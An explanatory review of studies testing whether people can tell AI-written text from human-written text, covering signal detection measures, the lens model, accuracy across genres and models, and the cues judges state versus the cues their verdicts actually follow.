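# What cues people use to tell AI-written text from human-written text

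## How judges are tested and scored

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write essays, product reviews, news stories and chat messages that readers often mistake for human writing. Psychologists and computer scientists use discrimination studies to test whether people can tell the difference. In these studies, participants, called judges, label each text "human" or "AI", and the researchers know the true source. A cue is anything in a text that a judge can notice and draw a conclusion from, such as a spelling mistake or a story about the writer's grandmother.

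Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, collected 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and early 2026 alone. The texts ranged from restaurant reviews to the personal statements of aspiring spine surgeons. The findings are also relevant to raters, the people who score or approve what an AI produces, because a rater who cannot check an answer has to rely mostly on its cues.

### Where the style of AI text comes from

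Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. The result, called a base model, is not yet much of an assistant. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a small base model that receives an instruction continues writing the instruction. Developers then fine-tune the model on sample requests and replies, and then train it on human preferences. Raters compare answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and use the comparisons directly.

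Preference training changes how chatbots write. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces the headers, lists and bold type in chatbot answers to raters, many of them technical and highly educated, who score tidy, structured writing higher. Preference training may also affect vocabulary. In an experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people chose between two versions of a text, one with more of the words that preference training seems to promote, and they picked that version 52.4% of the time. This slight preference reversed for pairs containing "nuanced", perhaps because readers already associated the word with AI. But even slight preferences can be magnified in training, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' biases and a taste for long answers among the things training may amplify.

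Base models can sound more like people than tuned assistants do. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared several older models with a collection of human writing, and the closest match overall was a base version of Llama 3.1. The comparison doesn't show whether preference training or other assistant tuning explains the difference, but it suggests that some of the cues judges notice reflect the preferences of people who rated model outputs during training.

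### Three designs, and what chance means in each

In the simplest design, a judge reads one text and says whether a human or an AI wrote it. If half the texts are AI, guessing or always answering "human" gets 50% right. If only one text in five is AI, always answering "human" gets 80% right. Researchers therefore tend to use equal numbers of each, and some don't tell judges the ratio. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), a reader who did not know the ratio rated 120 introductions to research articles, one at a time, on a scale from "sure it is human" to "sure it is AI".

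The human and AI texts also need to match in topic and length, or judges may be sorting them by those differences. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had German students and AI models write chat messages on the same topics. The two sets differed in length, so Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words.

In a side-by-side design, the judge sees a human text and an AI text together and must say which is which. Chance accuracy is again 50%, but it falls when the judge has more texts to choose from. For example, a judge who must find the one AI text among four will guess right 25% of the time.

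In a live chat test, a judge may talk to one hidden partner and decide whether it is a person or a program, or talk to one of each and decide which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used the paired form, with each judge chatting with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was given a persona prompt, which told it to write as a particular kind of person, judges chose it as the person 73% of the time. They were therefore right in only 27% of those rounds, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

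### Why accuracy is not enough

Two numbers describe how well a judge labels single texts. The true positive rate, H, is the share of AI texts that the judge labels AI. The false positive rate, F, is the share of human texts that the judge labels AI. When a test has equal numbers of AI and human texts, accuracy is the average of H and 1 − F, so it doesn't show how the judge's errors are split between the two kinds of text.

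Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives an example about memory for faces that also applies to texts. One judge labels 84% of the AI texts and 16% of the human texts as AI. A second, more suspicious judge labels 98% of the AI texts and half of the human texts as AI. The two can separate the sources equally well, even though their accuracies are 84% and 74%. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they answer "AI".

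Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems of this kind, keeps the two things apart. Suppose that each text gives the judge an impression of how AI-like it is. AI texts make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The judge sets a threshold and answers "AI" to whatever exceeds it. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold sits from the neutral point midway between them. Both follow from the two rates:

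d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d' of zero means that the judge cannot tell the sources apart. A negative c means that the judge leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means that the judge leans towards "human". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors omit the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses these meanings.

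*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) provides a real example with two groups of readers. Those who did not use AI for writing had an H of 56.7% and an F of 51.7%. The z values are 0.169 and 0.043, and d' is the difference, about 0.13. Those who often wrote with AI had an H of 92.7% and an F of 4.0%. Their z values are 1.454 and −1.751, so d' is about 3.2.

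| Judges | H | F | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wixted, balanced judge (invented) | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Wixted, suspicious judge (invented) | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.05 | −1.03 |
| Russell and colleagues, readers who do not write with AI | 56.7% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Russell and colleagues, readers who often do | 92.7% | 4.0% | 94.4% | 3.20 | 0.15 |
| 63 German-language thesis readers, in Ramos | 57% | 36% | 60.5% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
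| Reader of research introductions, in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0.00 |

The reader in the last row judged well and did not lean toward either answer. They got 108 of 120 introductions right, and mistook six AI-written ones for human and six human-written ones for AI.

These figures are not accurate to two decimal places. The body text of Russell and colleagues' paper gives slightly different false positive rates, 52.5% and 3.3%, which would make the two sensitivities 0.11 and 3.29. The rates are also averages over groups of four and five people, and calculating d' from averaged rates doesn't give exactly the average of the individual d' values. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only judges who are alike in both sensitivity and bias. Few studies report enough to check this, since most of those in Ramos's review give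 a single accuracy over all answers.

A judge who sees only a few texts may make no errors, which gives an H of 100% and an F of 0% and makes both z values infinite. The most common correction adjusts only these extreme rates, by half a text, so that 0% becomes 0.5/n and 100% becomes (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of texts the rate is based on. A judge who labels 30 AI texts and 30 human texts perfectly then gets a d' of about 4.3.

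The formula for d' assumes that a judge's impressions of human and AI texts follow normal curves of equal width. Researchers can test this assumption with graded answers, but not with a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. On a five-point scale, each possible cut-off gives its own pair of rates, and plotting these pairs traces a curve. The area under the curve equals the share of pairs the judge would get right if shown one human text and one AI text side by side.

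Percentages from different designs can't be compared directly. An unbiased judge with a d' of 2 scores about 84% on single texts and about 92% on pairs, with the same skill in both cases. A judge who sees two texts side by side doesn't need a threshold, so a tendency to answer "human" or "AI" doesn't affect the score, although a habit of picking the left-hand text still could.

A single rate is even weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In a paired design, where judges choose between an AI and a person, that rate would put them well below chance. If each judge met only one partner, the rate alone would not show how well judges could tell the two apart. Their sensitivity (d') would be zero if they also took real people for human 77% of the time,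 and about 0.9, which is modest but real, if they recognised 95% of real people.

### The lens model

Sensitivity measures how well a judge performs but doesn't explain why. To explain it, several researchers use the lens model, developed by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. In this model, a judge cannot see who wrote a text and must infer it from cues. The researcher measures the cues and fits two weighted sums to them. The first predicts the true source, and its weights reflect cue validity, which is how strongly each cue is associated with AI authorship. The second predicts the judge's verdicts, and its weights reflect cue use. Good judgement requires the two sets of weights to agree.

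Ledyard Tucker put this into an equation in 1964, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out in full:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- r is achievement, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true source.
- Re is predictability: how well the measured cues, weighted as well as possible, predict the true source.
- Rs is consistency: how well a fixed weighting of the same cues predicts the judge's verdicts.
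- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 when the judge weights the cues as the facts do, and negative when the judge reads them backwards.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the judge picks up something valid that the researcher did not measure, or combines cues in a way that a weighted sum misses.

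When C is zero, the second term drops out and achievement is the product of three numbers, so it is near zero if any one of them is. With graded answers, a constant bias shifts every rating by the same amount and leaves r unchanged, so the equation breaks down a judge's sensitivity but not their bias.

Across 259 tasks from five decades of research on judgement in general, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.55, with matching at 0.81, consistency at 0.80 and predictability at 0.79. (The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks.) A page of prose offers dozens of cues, and matching was lower in tasks with more than three cues (0.71) than in those with fewer (0.88).

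### Three ways to fail

The text may contain no valid cues, in which case Re is near zero and skill with the measured cues won't help. Researchers can check this without judges. In Laubrock's German chats, 34 measurable properties, such as word length and sentence length, predicted authorship with an Re of 0.56, or 0.40 on messages not used in the fitting. Valid cues were therefore available even to the judges who failed on those chats.

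A judge who ignores valid cues has a G near zero, and one who uses them in the wrong direction has a negative G. With Re at 0.56, Rs at 0.80 and C at zero, a judge whose G is 0.9 achieves a correlation of 0.40. If G is −0.5, the correlation is −0.22, which is worse than guessing. Laubrock found G values between −0.49 and −0.61 when the judges were language models. Most of the tuned models took long words and adjectives as signs of AI, though the students in these chats used more of both. Human judges in a separate experiment tended to rank the messages correctly, with an area under the curve of 0.82.

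Reversed cues also produce a d' reliably below zero. Laubrock points out that bias cannot do this, because moving the threshold affects both kinds of text alike. A reversal can have a simple explanation. A cue's validity depends on the kind of text, and a judge may apply a rule that worked well on another kind. Simple word-counting classifiers trained to separate AI news from human news also sorted the chats the wrong way round.

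The remaining failure is inconsistency. A judge may know the right cues but weigh them differently from one text to the next, through fatigue or a change of mind, which lowers Rs. In Karelaia and Hogarth's averages, judges had a mean achievement of 0.55, while a formula that applied each judge's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64.

A low Rs is ambiguous, though, because the judge may be relying fairly consistently on a cue that nobody measured. This is plausible with texts, where judges have to find the cues themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.13 in tasks of that sort, compared with 0.03 in tasks where the experimenter supplied the cue values.

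Asking judges which cues they used does not clear this up. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) apply the same framework to people rating AI answers. They note several possible reasons for a gap between the weight people say they give a cue and the weight they actually give it. People may lack insight into their own judgements or judge inconsistently. The researcher may also have measured the wrong thing, for example by counting words when the person was judging how informative the answer was.

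## How often people are right

Ramos concluded from 30 studies that people are generally unreliable at telling AI content from human content. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were reliably above the 50% expected from guessing, compared with three of seven for images and all three for voices. In 17 of the studies, the researchers themselves saw no convincing sign that people beat chance, and in six they reported that people did.

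Ramos searched one database, Scopus, and went through its 22,541 results in order of relevance, stopping at 1,200 because the last hundred contained nothing eligible. Ramos acknowledges that such a search can miss computer science preprints. The review doesn't include the study by Russell and colleagues, in which the majority vote of five people who often wrote with AI was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

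### Counting people or counting judgements

Ramos decided whether an estimate was above chance by putting a 95% confidence interval around it, which is roughly the range of true accuracies that fit the result. More observations make the interval narrower. Ramos counted each person as one observation, however many texts that person labelled.

In one of the studies, two raters read personal statements from applicants to a physical therapy programme and got 97% and 99% right. Ramos's formula, the Wilson interval, treats the raters as two observations and gives a range of about 33% to 100% around their 98% average. Because the range includes 50%, the result counts as no better than chance. The same would be true of any result from two raters, since even two perfect scores give a range that starts at 34%. With perfect scores, at least four raters are needed for the range to start above 50%.

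The formula suits a study in which each person makes one judgement, as was roughly the case for two expert poets in the review, who both picked out an AI poem. But a person can only score 99% by labelling dozens of statements, and someone guessing on just 20 would get 19 or more right about once in 50,000 attempts. The two raters could clearly tell the statements apart. How far this result applies to other people depends on both the number of raters and how much their scores differ. These two scores differed by two points, which gives a standard interval for their average of about 85% to 100%.

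*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared pairs of texts that people had written with AI help. One writer in each pair had seen a warning about AI detection, and judges picked that writer's text as the human one in 54% of 1,999 comparisons. The paper counts each comparison as a separate observation, which gives an interval of 52% to 56%, above chance. Ramos's method would count only the 251 judges, which widens the interval to 48% to 60%, and would therefore classify the same result as chance.

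| Study | People | Judgements | Result | Interval from people | Interval from judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, in Ramos | 80 | 800 | about 50% | 39–61% | 47–53% |
| Phishing content, in Ramos | 21 | about 250 | 57% | 36–75% | 51–63% |
| Warned writers, in *Can Humans Detect AI?* | 251 | 1,999 | 54% | 48–60% | 52–56% |
| Research introductions, in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* | 1 | 120 | 90% | 17–100% | 83–94% |

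Confidence intervals calculated from individual judgements are usually too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be similar, as do answers about the same text. A better analysis would use each person's score and allow for differences between texts. Ramos could not do this because most of the available data were pooled percentages.

The count of two in 24 therefore partly reflects study size. Twelve of the 21 text studies had 21 participants or fewer, and with 21 participants, accuracy must exceed 71% to count as above chance under the formula. Five medical professionals who judged reports on spine scans were 78% right, but their interval runs from 36% to 96%, which is compatible with both guessing and near-perfect judgement. Ramos also gives a weighted average of 58% for seven studies of application statements, essays and manuscripts, none of which is above chance by itself.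 Those seven studies had 178 raters in total, and the same formula gives an interval of 51% to 65% for their combined accuracy. The studies are too different for the pooled figure to mean much, but a small real ability can easily go undetected when small studies are tested separately.

Some of the null results are much firmer. The 800 judgements of restaurant reviews make a real ability unlikely, and 60 trainee teachers were right about 49.9% of student essays. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right about 50–52% of online self-presentations. Most of the accuracies Ramos gives for text are between 50% and 67%. "Near chance" fairly describes many of these groups, but the review doesn't establish that people in general cannot tell AI-written text from human-written text.

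The review's lowest figure, 28%, comes from 20 university instructors who judged translations from English into Arabic. As Ramos quotes it, the figure is a true positive rate, the chance that an instructor recognised a machine translation. Without the matching rate for human translations, we can't tell whether the instructors read the cues backwards or just tended to answer "human".

### A news study with few human texts

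Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who made each judgement on a slider from 0 (certainly machine) to 100 (certainly human). The AI fragments came from six older models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to small models that anyone can download. The researchers used persona prompts and checked the AI fragments for factual consistency so that invented facts would not give them away.

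The average ratings of human and AI fragments differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Treated as a sensitivity (d'), that difference means an unbiased judge would label 51% of texts correctly. The average ratings for the six models were all between 44 and 55 on the slider, with no statistically significant differences between models.

However, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the models with each other, and included human fragments for reference. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 were of human writing, and the true difference could easily be 0.3 in either direction. The published numbers also conflict, because each participant supposedly judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, over twice the reported total.

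Pooling everyone's ratings may also hide some ability to tell AI text from human text. Loth and colleagues found two groups of participants, "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to nearly everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. Combining these groups widens the spread of the ratings, which shrinks the standardised difference even if each person can tell the sources apart a little.

Because nearly every text was AI-written, anyone who tended to answer "machine" would look accurate. Participants who said they knew more about fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), and accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30. Both patterns could reflect how readily participants answered "machine" as much as how well they could tell AI text from human text.

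### Results above chance

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) ran a better-balanced test of fairly ordinary readers in *TURING*. Their 214 participants judged texts in ten genres, drawn from a pool of 500, half of them written by humans. Across the 7,943 judgements that passed quality checks, participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". This is above chance whether the interval is calculated from people (52% to 65%) or from judgements (58% to 60%). The ability is modest, equivalent to a d' of about 0.5 for an unbiased judge.

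In *The invisible author*, Szabó, Krizsai and Deme (2026) asked 576 Hungarian readers whether people or GPT-3.5 had written a set of stories, and 66% of the answers were right. This is one of the two text results that Ramos accepts as above chance. The readers recognised the AI stories more often than the human ones. Age, gender, occupation and self-reported skill with AI made no difference.

Readers did much better with medical answers in *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*. They recognised 154 of 160 answers by human specialists and 112 of 160 by chatbots, an overall accuracy of 83% and a d' of about 2.3. Their mistakes were mostly in taking chatbot answers for human ones.

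People can also recognize AI text in short messages. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI messages in Laubrock's 25-word German chats. Some of the prompts included one student's messages as a style guide, and a later revision addressed what students had said still sounded like AI. Even so, the human judges achieved an area under the curve of 0.82. This corresponds to a d' of about 1.3, at which an unbiased judge would classify about 74% of single messages correctly.

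At the other extreme, *Ability of AI detection tools and humans* reports an accuracy of only 19%. Guessing would not have given 50%, because the texts included AI drafts that people had edited, and raters could answer "mixture". Of 60 texts that were purely human or purely AI, raters called 29 a mixture. They were right about eight of the other 31, which is worse than guessing, but the sample is very small.

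### Why the results differ so much

Genre makes a large difference even when the judges and the model stay the same. Chein and colleagues (2024) asked 203 people about texts by GPT-3.5, and they were 57% right on news and 78% right on social media comments. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) list this result in a table of earlier work in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, and also ran a larger comparison. In their study, 19 specialists in language models judged texts in their native languages, which covered nine languages in all, with an average accuracy of 87.6%. In Vietnamese, with the same paired design, accuracy was 80% on news and 51% on Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because they train on so much of it.

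No genre is easy for everyone, though. Wang's specialists were 80% to 100% accurate on news in every language they tried, while Chein's participants were barely above chance on news. A single specialist often judged a whole dataset, so some of the differences between genres may be due to differences between people.

Text length explains little of the difference in accuracy between studies. The German chat judges did well with at most 25 words, while in Ramos's review, 20 experienced surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. Chein's participants found comments easier to judge than news articles, which are usually longer. Still, a longer text gives a judge more cues, and Wang and colleagues attribute the 50% accuracy of their Arabic tweet judge to the tweets' short length and dialect.

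Pairing raises accuracy by a predictable amount, so its share of a gap between two results can be calculated. Wang's Russian specialists were 80% right on academic summaries shown one at a time and 100% right on news articles shown in pairs. An unbiased judge who gets 80% of single texts right has a d' of about 1.7 and should get about 88% of pairs right. The remaining 12 points must come from something else, such as the change of genre. Pairing also doesn't help a judge who sees no difference between the texts, as the Vietnamese Wikipedia result shows.

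Telling people that they might be dealing with an AI may matter more. Kober, Streit and Wood (2026) had 21 women converse with a partner who was either a person or an AI. This is the other text study whose result Ramos accepts as above chance. Participants who knew beforehand that the partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not been warned. If human and AI partners were about equally common, greater suspicion alone could not explain the difference, because more suspicious participants would identify more AIs but also mistake more humans for AIs. People who know the question in advance probably look for evidence during the conversation, while the others have to answer from memory.

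The sample is small, and Ramos's intervals are wide, from 64% to 95% for the warned result and from 32% to 71% for the unwarned result. If the effect is real, most discrimination studies overstate how often people notice AI text in daily life, because their judges know from the start that some of the texts are AI.

Accuracy also depends on how the AI text was prompted. Wang and colleagues asked their specialists to write new prompts that told the models to add specific details, avoid formulaic structure and vary the length and tone. When the same specialists judged new texts from 13 of the datasets, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Formatting may also have made the original texts easier to tell apart, because the AI texts often contained bullet points and heading symbols, while the human texts may have lost their formatting when researchers collected and converted them.

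### From GPT-2 to the models of 2026

Early results suggested a simple decline. Clark and colleagues (2021) tested people on stories, news articles and recipes, and *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* gives their accuracies as 58% for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 50% for its successor, GPT-3. Training the judges helped only a little, raising accuracy to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*

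Szabó's readers were right 66% of the time with GPT-3.5, a newer model than GPT-3, so accuracy did not stay at 50% as models improved. One possible reason is that GPT-3 was a base model, while GPT-3.5 had gone through the training that gives chatbots their recognisable style. The studies also differed in their genres and readers, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

Evidence on models from 2026 is still limited and mixed. The German chat judges were tested on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the single reader who was right about 90% of research introductions read text by Claude. But in August, dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported a study in which readers could not tell the difference. An average near chance can also hide opposite tendencies among readers, as it did for the 69 translators in *Can professional translators identify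 machine-generated text?* (2026). About one in six correctly told two stories by GPT-4o from a human one, and nearly as many got them the wrong way round.

AI text still contains plenty of evidence about its source. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2, given only a simple prompt, can recognise AI text about as well as specialised detection software and can often name the company whose model wrote it. Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants were right 59% of the time, while two automated detectors reached 88% on the same texts.

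## The reasons judges give and the cues their verdicts follow

If detectors do so much better than readers on the same texts, the readers must be overlooking valid cues or misreading them. To find out which, researchers first have to establish what cues the readers used. Laubrock points out that researchers can examine a language model's internal states directly, but can only infer a person's use of cues from their verdicts. Researchers have four main ways to make this inference, and each can miss something.

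### Four ways to find the cues

The simplest way to find out which cues people use is to ask judges for their reasons and sort the answers into categories. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023), 32 of 42 participants gave reasons related to the text's structure. They thought that long texts with long sentences on one subject came from an AI, and that punctuation errors came from a person. Asking can reveal cues that researchers hadn't thought to measure. But judges may not know why they reached their verdicts, and may repeat common beliefs about AI writing instead.

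Wikipedia editors can tag a page as AI-generated and add a reason. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 of these tags from the English edition, about half of them with a reason. They also surveyed high school students and undergraduates in Vermont. The students thought neutral, unemotional writing sounded like AI, while the Wikipedia editors thought enthusiastic, promotional writing did. Morgenstern and colleagues suggest that people often flag text because it doesn't suit its setting, which would explain why the same quality can seem human in one place and artificial in another.

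The editors also share a page that lists the signs of AI writing, and new taggers borrow its wording. Over time the editors gave shorter reasons, and they increasingly cited only a community noticeboard and no feature of the text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the reasons reflect what a few active editors had learned to look for. Morgenstern and colleagues did not test whether the editors were right.

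The lens model uses regression to predict verdicts from measured features, without relying on the judges' own accounts. This can reveal cues that judges use without knowing it, but only if the researcher has measured them. It is also hard to separate the effects of features that occur together. Texts with many contractions tend to have short words too, so a regression may attribute verdicts to the wrong feature. And if half of the judges take spelling mistakes as a sign of AI while the other half take them as a sign of a person, the effects can cancel out and mistakes will seem not to matter.

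A controlled experiment can show that a cue causes a verdict. The researcher changes one feature of a text, keeps everything else the same and sees whether the verdicts change. This is easier with a spelling mistake, which can be added without altering the rest of the text, than with warmth, because making a text warmer changes many of its words. These experiments can show that people respond to a cue, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary texts or whether it helps distinguish AI-written texts from human-written ones there.

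In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models*, Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 write relationship advice, then asked new participants to judge who had written it. With ordinary instructions, the judges distinguished the two sources well, with an area under the curve of 0.83. When the instructions asked writers to sound human, this fell to 0.62. GPT-4's texts had become much more convincing, while people's texts seemed no more human than before. The instruction clearly changed cues that mattered to judges, but it changed many at once, which made it hard to isolate any one of them. Empathy was an obvious candidate, so the researchers tested it in a separate experiment. They concluded that a model can write with empathy and not seem human, and can seem human without empathy.

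The remaining option is to train a model on texts and judges' verdicts, then test how well it predicts the verdicts on new texts. The model can use any pattern in the wording, including ones that nobody has named. But good predictions show only that the verdicts follow some pattern; they don't identify it. The method also requires judges to agree to some extent, because a model that uses only the text can't predict different verdicts from two people who read the same text.

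### The profile experiments

The best-known study of these cues, *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), was done before ChatGPT's release. It combined stated reasons, regression and trained predictors in six experiments with 4,600 participants and 7,600 online profiles. The human profiles came from Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on the job site Guru. For the AI profiles, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 on about 29,000 real host profiles, and GPT-3 on larger collections of dating and freelance profiles. Both models imitated ordinary people describing themselves in 30 to 90 words, and neither was a chatbot.

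Participants in the three main experiments each rated 12 or 16 profiles, half of them AI-generated, on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" answers as suspicion of AI. With those answers counted this way, participants judged 53.8% of the profiles to be human-written, and their accuracy was near chance, at the 50% to 52% that *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites. Some participants in the dating experiment could earn a bonus for getting at least nine of 12 profiles right, but they did no better than the others. Participants in the freelance experiment who learned after each answer whether it was correct also did no better than the others.

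Halfway through the study, participants explained one of their verdicts, and two researchers categorized a sample of 800 explanations. About 40% concerned content. Participants took specific details and mentions of family as signs of a person, and generic or nonsensical statements as signs of an AI. Grammar accounted for 28% of explanations and tone for 24%. Warm, personal writing seemed human to participants, while monotonous or impersonal writing seemed artificial. They disagreed about whether errors were a sign of AI (7% of explanations) or of a human (5%).

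Jakesch and colleagues then measured about 180 features of the profiles. Software counted most of them, and 1,300 other people, hired online, marked profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The researchers narrowed the list to 15 features and fitted two regressions, one predicting whether participants would suspect AI and the other whether an AI had written the profile.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that profiles with more of the feature were more likely to arouse suspicion (cue use) or to come from an AI (cue validity). A ratio below 1 means the opposite. The widths of the published confidence intervals suggest that each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature. An odds ratio of 1.105 is a small effect, which would raise a 46% chance of suspicion to about 48.5%.

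| Cue | Cue use: suspected of being AI | Cue validity: really AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | | |
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Conversational words | 0.947 | 0.898 |
| **Reversed** | | |
| Grammatical issues | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 |
| **Irrelevant or unused** | | |
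| Second-person pronouns | 1.059 | 0.970 (no clear effect) |
| Filler words | 1.009 (no clear effect) | 1.119 |
| Swear words | 0.969 | 0.965 (no clear effect) |
| "Authentic" words | 0.946 | 0.945 (no clear effect) |
| Focus on the past | 0.938 | 1.002 (no clear effect) |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | 0.992 (no clear effect) |
| Family words | 0.910 | 1.014 (no clear effect) |
| Number of words | 0.904 | 1.076 (no clear effect) |

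Participants correctly took nonsense and repetition as signs of AI writing. But they also suspected long words and unusual word pairs, which were more common in human writing, and trusted contractions, which were more common in AI writing. Many of their other cues did not distinguish AI profiles from human ones. For example, a profile that mentioned a wife and two sons seemed more human, but the models were trained on thousands of profiles about families and wrote about family as often as people did.

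The directions in the table are specific to these models and profiles. Kleinberg and colleagues' judges did far better with text from plainly prompted GPT-4, and the usual signs of AI text have changed too. Daniel Tabach writes in *Can Humans Detect AI?* that AI output often avoids contractions. If so, treating contractions as a sign of human writing would have helped readers of that output, although it misled readers of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 profiles.

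### Where the reasons and the verdicts part

The reasons judges gave differ from the features that predicted their verdicts in the regression. Judges were more likely to think longer profiles were human-written, and length predicted their verdicts about as strongly as nonsense did, but none of the researchers' categories of stated reasons mentions length. Words such as "I" and "me" had the strongest correlation with the verdicts of all the measured features (−0.21, meaning less suspicion), but only 4% of the explanations mentioned first-person speech. In 3% of the explanations, judges cited unusual words as a sign of a human author, which was correct for these profiles, but judges overall were more likely to think profiles with unusual words were AI-written.

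Part of this gap may come from how participants worded their reasons. In 10% of the explanations, participants called a profile "genuinely personal" or something similar, and they may have been responding to its many uses of "I". Those who praised a profile's detail may have been responding partly to its length. Each participant also explained just one verdict, and probably gave the reason that stood out most. The explanations can therefore be sincere but leave out much of what influenced the verdicts.

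Research on lying had already found a similar gap between the reasons people give and the cues their judgements follow. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, combined studies of how people decide whether a speaker is lying. When asked how they spot a liar, people most often say that liars avoid eye contact, which was the most common belief in 51 of the 58 countries in one survey. But eye contact had a correlation of only −0.15 with judgements of lying, weaker than most of the 66 cues that Hartwig and Bond examined. Judgements depended far more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent or ambivalent, which people rarely mention.

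### Predicting the verdicts

Jakesch and colleagues' regression correctly predicted 57.6% of the verdicts on profiles it had not seen. A small version of GPT-2, trained on the profiles and verdicts without any list of features, predicted 58.1%. Always guessing "human" would have matched about 54% of the verdicts, so both models did only modestly better.

The researchers then tested these predictors further by generating many new profiles and keeping the fifth that the predictors rated most likely to pass as human. New participants who saw a sample of these selected profiles judged them to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for real human profiles and 51.6% for unselected AI profiles. The figure was 71% for the freelance profiles, which the researchers selected using both predictors together.

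Such weak predictors can produce such a large difference because a single verdict depends heavily on who gives it, and averaging over many people evens out those differences. The fit of the published regression implies a correlation of roughly 0.16 between its predictions and single verdicts. The top fifth of profiles would score about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, which at that correlation should add about 11 percentage points to the share of "human" verdicts. The actual difference was 14 points.

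The predictions held for new readers and new texts, which is good evidence that people share some cues. The result doesn't show which cues influenced the readers, since the selected profiles differed from the others in many ways at once. The selection also didn't require a better language model, because the researchers only chose among AI profiles that the same models had written.

### Did wrong cues cause the failure?

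Jakesch and colleagues argue that participants did little better than guess partly because they relied on misleading cues. Their main evidence is that a simple rule was more accurate. It classified a profile as AI-written if at least a third of the people who labelled it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. The profiles therefore contained usable cues, and the researchers conclude that participants judged less accurately because they also used misleading ones.

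The comparison favours the rule, however, because the rule draws on two or three readers for each profile, all looking specifically for these faults, while the 51.7% is for people judging alone. A typical labeller marked 13.6% of the AI profiles and 9.6% of the human ones as nonsensical, and 12.7% and 7.1% as repetitive. If few profiles received both labels from the same person, one reader relying only on these two cues would be right about 55% of the time. That would still improve on 51.7%, but by only about half as much as the published comparison suggests.

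Participants also agreed with each other very little. Jakesch and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who read the same profile gave the same verdict, "human" or "AI", about 54% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The researchers point out that even this slight agreement must come from something the participants shared. But shared cues, right or wrong, can explain only a small part of each person's verdict. Even a perfect model of how those cues affected verdicts would predict only about 61% of individual verdicts correctly.

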